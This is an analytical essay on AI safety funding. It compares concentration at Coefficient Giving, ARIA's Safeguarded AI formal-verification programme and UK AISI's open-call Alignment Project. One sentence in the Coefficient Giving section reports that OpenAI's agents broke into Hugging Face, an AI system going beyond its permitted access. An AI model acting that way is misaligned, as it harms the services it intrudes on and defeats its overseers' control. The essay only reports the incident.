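Dependence on one large funder also makes that funder's mistakes more serious. If one of twenty equal funders wrongly dismisses an agenda, the other nineteen can still support it. If a funder that provides most of the money dismisses it, the agenda may be left with small grants, which achieve little when the work needs a minimum amount of funding. Berger says the funder does not rely on a single theory of how to make AI go well. That reduces the danger, though every grant still has to meet one organisation's standards.

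Grantees may also hesitate to criticise their main source of income. The problem extends to the press, since *Transformer*, which covers AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

New donors may soon reduce this dependence. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated these pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan notes that this is a projection, not a commitment. Only part of this money would go to AI safety.

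More donors would not necessarily make the field's funding independent, because their fortunes could fall together. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the AI companies it examines. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely those companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are also heavily exposed to such a fall. One person he consulted thought the loss might matter less because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled. But organisations would still have to lay off people they had trained, and progress might resume.

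Coefficient Giving's donors have tried to limit one conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple's stake was worth about $500 million by late 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they moved it to a nonprofit vehicle so that any large profit would go to philanthropy. They have no stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving supported OpenAI early on but still funds scrutiny of the company through Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

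### What the funder has published about its returns

Berger writes that he struggled for years to describe the funder's track record clearly. The summary he now uses credits its global health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives and its animal welfare grants with improving the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals. For AI safety, it says the funder "jumpstarted" the field and supported people who went on to do important work. It does not estimate how much research a dollar bought or whether larger grants bought more per dollar.

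The closest thing to a measured result is MATS's report that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Because MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, many alumni might have entered the field without it. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better estimate the programme's effect. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS.

Coefficient Giving uses growth in its spending as a rough sign that it is finding more good opportunities. Spending could also rise because donors are in a hurry or staff have lowered their standards, so it is not a measure of results. The success of a few early grantees is not one either, unless Coefficient Giving also publishes how the others turned out.

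Open Philanthropy had a better plan for learning from its OpenAI grant. It promised informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, to assess whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading AI research group, and whether the two organisations' leaders still agreed on the main risks. In the May 2026 discussion, a critic called for public reflection on what had gone wrong with that grant. If the funder published similar questions with each grant above $20 million and answered them a few years later, outsiders could check how well it chooses.

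## Focused programmes and open calls in government funding

Governments also fund AI safety research, but under rules that mostly don't apply to private funders such as Coefficient Giving. Two British programmes have made opposite choices about whether to concentrate their funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into a single technical idea, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) invited proposals from researchers in many fields for its Alignment Project, which divided about £27 million among about 60 of the proposals.

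### One idea and about fifty projects

Safeguarded AI is a bet on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system always meets its specification. ARIA chose the subject partly because there had been very little research on quantitative safety guarantees for AI. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a proof that its actions met agreed safety limits. ARIA hoped a working example would build international support for deploying powerful AI only in this way.

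The work had three parts, which ARIA calls technical areas: tools for describing systems and checking proofs, AI models that could use the tools, and applications such as balancing an energy grid.

Although every team works on the same idea, ARIA has spread the money widely. It lists 22 theory projects and chose six teams to study how the technology should fit into society. Nine more teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A £14.2 million call for software tools was expected to support three to six teams (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*), and eight cybersecurity projects followed in 2026. That makes roughly fifty projects, averaging a little over £1 million each. One theory grant at the University of Oxford was worth £682,000, a sum the Alignment Project could also have awarded.

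The programme is concentrated because ARIA intends its parts to fit together. All 22 theory projects contribute to one dissertation-length definition of the languages that the tools will use. This could make each project more valuable than it would be alone, but it also means that many could fail together. The languages rest largely on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures combine. If it proves too clumsy for real systems, the tools built on it will work less well too.

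### A director who can stop the work

ARIA gives its programme directors a lot of authority. According to ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), outside experts review the proposals, but the director leads the selection and recommends a set of projects that work well together. The director must justify these choices to colleagues before they become final.

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, used this authority in November 2025 to cancel its largest planned award, which would have given £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to one nonprofit to develop the AI models. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably reject all of them because he now expected AI companies to develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls the chief technology officer asking,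 "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed on a call.

More changes followed over the next year:

| Date | Change | ARIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Cancelled the £18 million award and moved the money to tools | AI companies were likely to develop the abilities themselves |
| Early 2026 | Dropped a second round of applications in areas such as energy, and turned to cybersecurity | AI had advanced faster than expected, and companies had released risky models openly |
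| By May 2026 | Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director | Dalrymple chose to become an adviser |
| May 2026 | Stopped aiming for early international agreement on gatekeepers | Agreement had become less likely |
| By December 2026 | Funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million | To test whether AI can help prove that widely used software is secure |

Dalrymple's decision depended on what others would spend. If AI companies were about to pay for the same abilities, another £18 million would add little, whatever the shape of the returns curve. His forecast has some support from a 2025 test that ARIA cites, in which general-purpose models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. These results did not require a specialised nonprofit, but they come from a benchmark, and such a nonprofit might have improved considerably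 on the 27%.

The cancellation also hurt applicants. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for an award it then withdrew. It protected the other grantees better. It left the theory and tools contracts unchanged, let the nine application teams finish their first phase, and considered extensions for the few that had made exceptional progress.

### Proofs in eight-week cycles

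The cybersecurity teams write pieces of critical software and prove that the software is secure. ARIA's call offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million for 10 to 15 months. The teams work in eight-week cycles, starting with six weeks of building and proving. An independent team then spends a week trying to break the software. In the last week, the cybersecurity teams study the attacks and agree on a new target with ARIA's staff. ARIA may add money if a team's software is nearly ready for real use.

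This schedule is realistic only if AI has made proofs take much less work. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a team of four would verify about 1,700 lines in 15 months. If AI made the work ten times faster, the same team could verify all of seL4 in about eight months.

Cheaper proofs would reduce the funding this kind of research needs before it is useful, since a partly verified program may still have a flaw that an attacker can exploit. However, computing will use up some of the savings on salaries. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on it in each cycle. Over seven cycles that could reach £1.4 million, nearly half of a £3 million grant.

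ARIA borrowed the approach partly from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. HACMS put verified software, including seL4, into real vehicles such as a manned helicopter, where it held up against sustained attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The programme shows that a focused government effort can produce a convincing demonstration, but ARIA cites it because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such efforts fail. HACMS also had a head start because the researchers who verified seL4 had published their work in 2009, so others had already paid much of the fixed cost, as with Weaver's grantees.

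### The Alignment Project's open call

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million (AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025)). By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to about £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of that total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include charities, Microsoft, Anthropic, public bodies in Canada and Australia, and ARIA, which has therefore contributed to both focused programmes and open calls.

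Applicants had to address how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, how to design systems that do not try to, or both. UK AISI published more detailed questions for each discipline, but welcomed projects that were not on the list (AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*). It also encouraged newcomers to the field to apply.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million across 60 projects is an average of £450,000 each. Grantees can also get cloud computing and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers. According to DIGIT, up to £5 million in cloud credits was available at launch.

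The winning projects rest on different assumptions. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system with as little agency as possible. A group of economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what designers should make them forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. If one of these ideas is wrong, the others could still work, whereas ARIA's teams all depend on formal verification. Business Today reported that OpenAI gave a similar reason for its donation, saying it wanted to support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods stop working.

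Before the Alignment Project, UK AISI ran two programmes of smaller grants. One gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each for research on the risks AI poses to critical infrastructure and society. The other, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on questions such as misuse and cyberattacks (AI Security Institute's *Grants*). The Alignment Project raised the upper limit fivefold but still made many separate awards.

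### The missing second round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised to open a second round that summer. In August it said in its notice *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants would follow. Some of the project's leaders had left in June to found Resolution, which may have contributed to the change, but the notice gives no reason.

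The delay matters because the Alignment Project makes most of its judgements at the start. UK AISI can stop paying a project that misses its milestones, which limits the loss from a bad choice. Giving a promising project ten times as much money is harder without another funding round. The coalition has said it may consider larger grants in the future, so a second stage is still possible.

An ARIA programme director can move money between parts of a programme without waiting for a round of applications, but one person's mistaken forecast can then redirect the whole programme.

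Neither programme has produced many results yet. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. Two of the theory grantees, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining mathematical certificates that a system stays stable. ARIA had closed at least seven of the 22 theory projects by September 2026, but a project may close because it has finished. The Alignment Project announced its grants less than a year ago, and research on training AI systems often takes longer.

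More results will not directly show which design is better, because ARIA now mainly wants secure software while UK AISI wants AI systems that behave as people intend. There is no common measure for comparing a useful firewall with a useful theory of training. Comparing the two funders does show how quickly each could change course and what it had to know first.

### Which design could detect a threshold

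If several of the Alignment Project's grantees achieve little, their ideas may be wrong, or £450,000 may be too little to test them. UK AISI could compare results by grant size, since its largest grants are 20 times its smallest. But applicants asked for different sums because they planned different work, so the comparison would have the same problems as the studies of Canadian professors.

A better test would compare projects that share an agenda with projects that have one to themselves. Six grants for closely related work could take an agenda past a threshold that no single grant would reach. The table uses the curve from the $30 million example, now in pounds. It assumes that nobody else funds the agendas and that grants for the same agenda work together as well as one large grant:

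| Agendas among the 60 projects | Spending on each (£ million) | Value from each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.35 | 0.018 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 0.068 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 0.448 | 1.34 |

The same 60 grants produce eleven times as much when they support three agendas as when they support 60. An open call can get this benefit if the funder chooses projects that build on each other. If clustered projects made much more progress per pound than isolated ones, that would suggest convex returns, though the institute would have to allow for the possibility that popular agendas are popular because they are better.

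ARIA has the opposite difficulty, because it supports a single agenda at one level of funding and has no other agenda or level to compare. Its eight-week cycles provide frequent measurements, and teams cannot easily exaggerate their progress because independent attackers test the software. If teams verified more in each successive cycle for the same money, returns would appear to be rising.

They might be rising only because AI models had improved. To test this, a team could occasionally repeat an early target with the newest model. Any gain on the old target would be mostly due to the model, and any further improvement would be due to the team's own tools and experience. It would be better for a second team to do the repeat, because the first team's practice on that target would blur the result.

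ARIA learns much less about the theory from the cycles. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she published as director, that she expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends in late 2027. If the languages have produced little by then, ARIA will not know whether the agenda needed more money, more time or different mathematics.

### The rules on public money

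Both programmes had to let researchers compete on equal terms. UK AISI published its five criteria in advance and answered applicants' questions in a shared document, so that nobody got private advice before the first deadline. Each shortlisted team then worked with a member of staff for four weeks, and a panel that excluded those staff assessed the final applications (AI Security Institute's *How to apply*). ARIA asks reviewers to withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict of interest. Such rules are especially important in a small field. Bengio, for example, is on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and his organisation LawZero received one of its grants.

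Fair competitions for funding take time. The Alignment Project announced its awards almost seven months after it opened, although it had planned to tell applicants by November 2025. ARIA planned to choose its cybersecurity teams within ten or eleven weeks. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's $160 million six weeks after the first conversation, without inviting anyone else to compete. A government department that awarded money this way would have to explain to rejected researchers and taxpayers why nobody else could apply.

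Governments also want some of the benefit at home. ARIA normally requires more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK, though it makes exceptions for uniquely qualified teams. The requirement reduces the number of candidates, which weakens a strategy that depends on finding the best one. UK AISI accepted applications from anywhere, and its grantees work in eight countries.

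Auditors need to see that public money bought what the funder agreed to pay for. UK AISI pays grantees monthly, after they have spent the money and reported on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A new nonprofit that spends £40,000 a month therefore needs at least that much in the bank before it can start. This fixed cost is little burden for universities and other better-funded applicants, which can easily wait for payment.

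Milestones can also work against agendas with convex returns. A team that expects nothing for two years and then a breakthrough has little to report in its sixth month, so it will find progress reports harder to write than a team with quick, modest results. The first team can promise to hire staff or build tools by certain dates, but meeting those deadlines does not show that the idea is good.

Annual budgets also create a risk that funding will stop before an agenda reaches its threshold. Suppose an agenda needs four years of money to reach that point, and ministers have an 80% chance of renewing it each year after the first. The chance that the money lasts all four years is about 51%. If funding stopped after two years, an agenda with diminishing returns would still have its early results, but one that had not reached its threshold might have nothing. Governments can reduce this risk by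 setting aside money for several years at once.

Budgets can also grow suddenly. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. About two months earlier, the institute had said that a new alignment round was unlikely that year. The announcement focused mostly on cyber and biological threats, so the money may not lead to a new alignment round. If it does, staff will have to find good projects quickly, without some of the people who chose the first group.

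Few other governments have comparable programmes. Canada's AI safety institute supported four Canadian researchers through the Alignment Project (Amii, 2026), so its spending provides no evidence about a different design. The US counterpart of UK AISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. That budget was smaller than the Alignment Project's first round.

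Finally, officials have to consider how a failure would look. If one nonprofit wastes £18 million, critics can easily put it in a headline. Forty failed grants of £450,000 waste the same amount, but few people would hear about any of them. Officials therefore have a reason to spread money even when they believe concentrating it would achieve more. They may also keep paying for a large project they have lost faith in, because stopping it would draw attention to the original decision. ARIA published Dalrymple's own account of cancelling the £18 million award, which suggests its leaders were not embarrassed. But he cancelled it before anyone had received the money. Doing so two years later, when a new organisation and its staff depended on the funding, would have been much harder.
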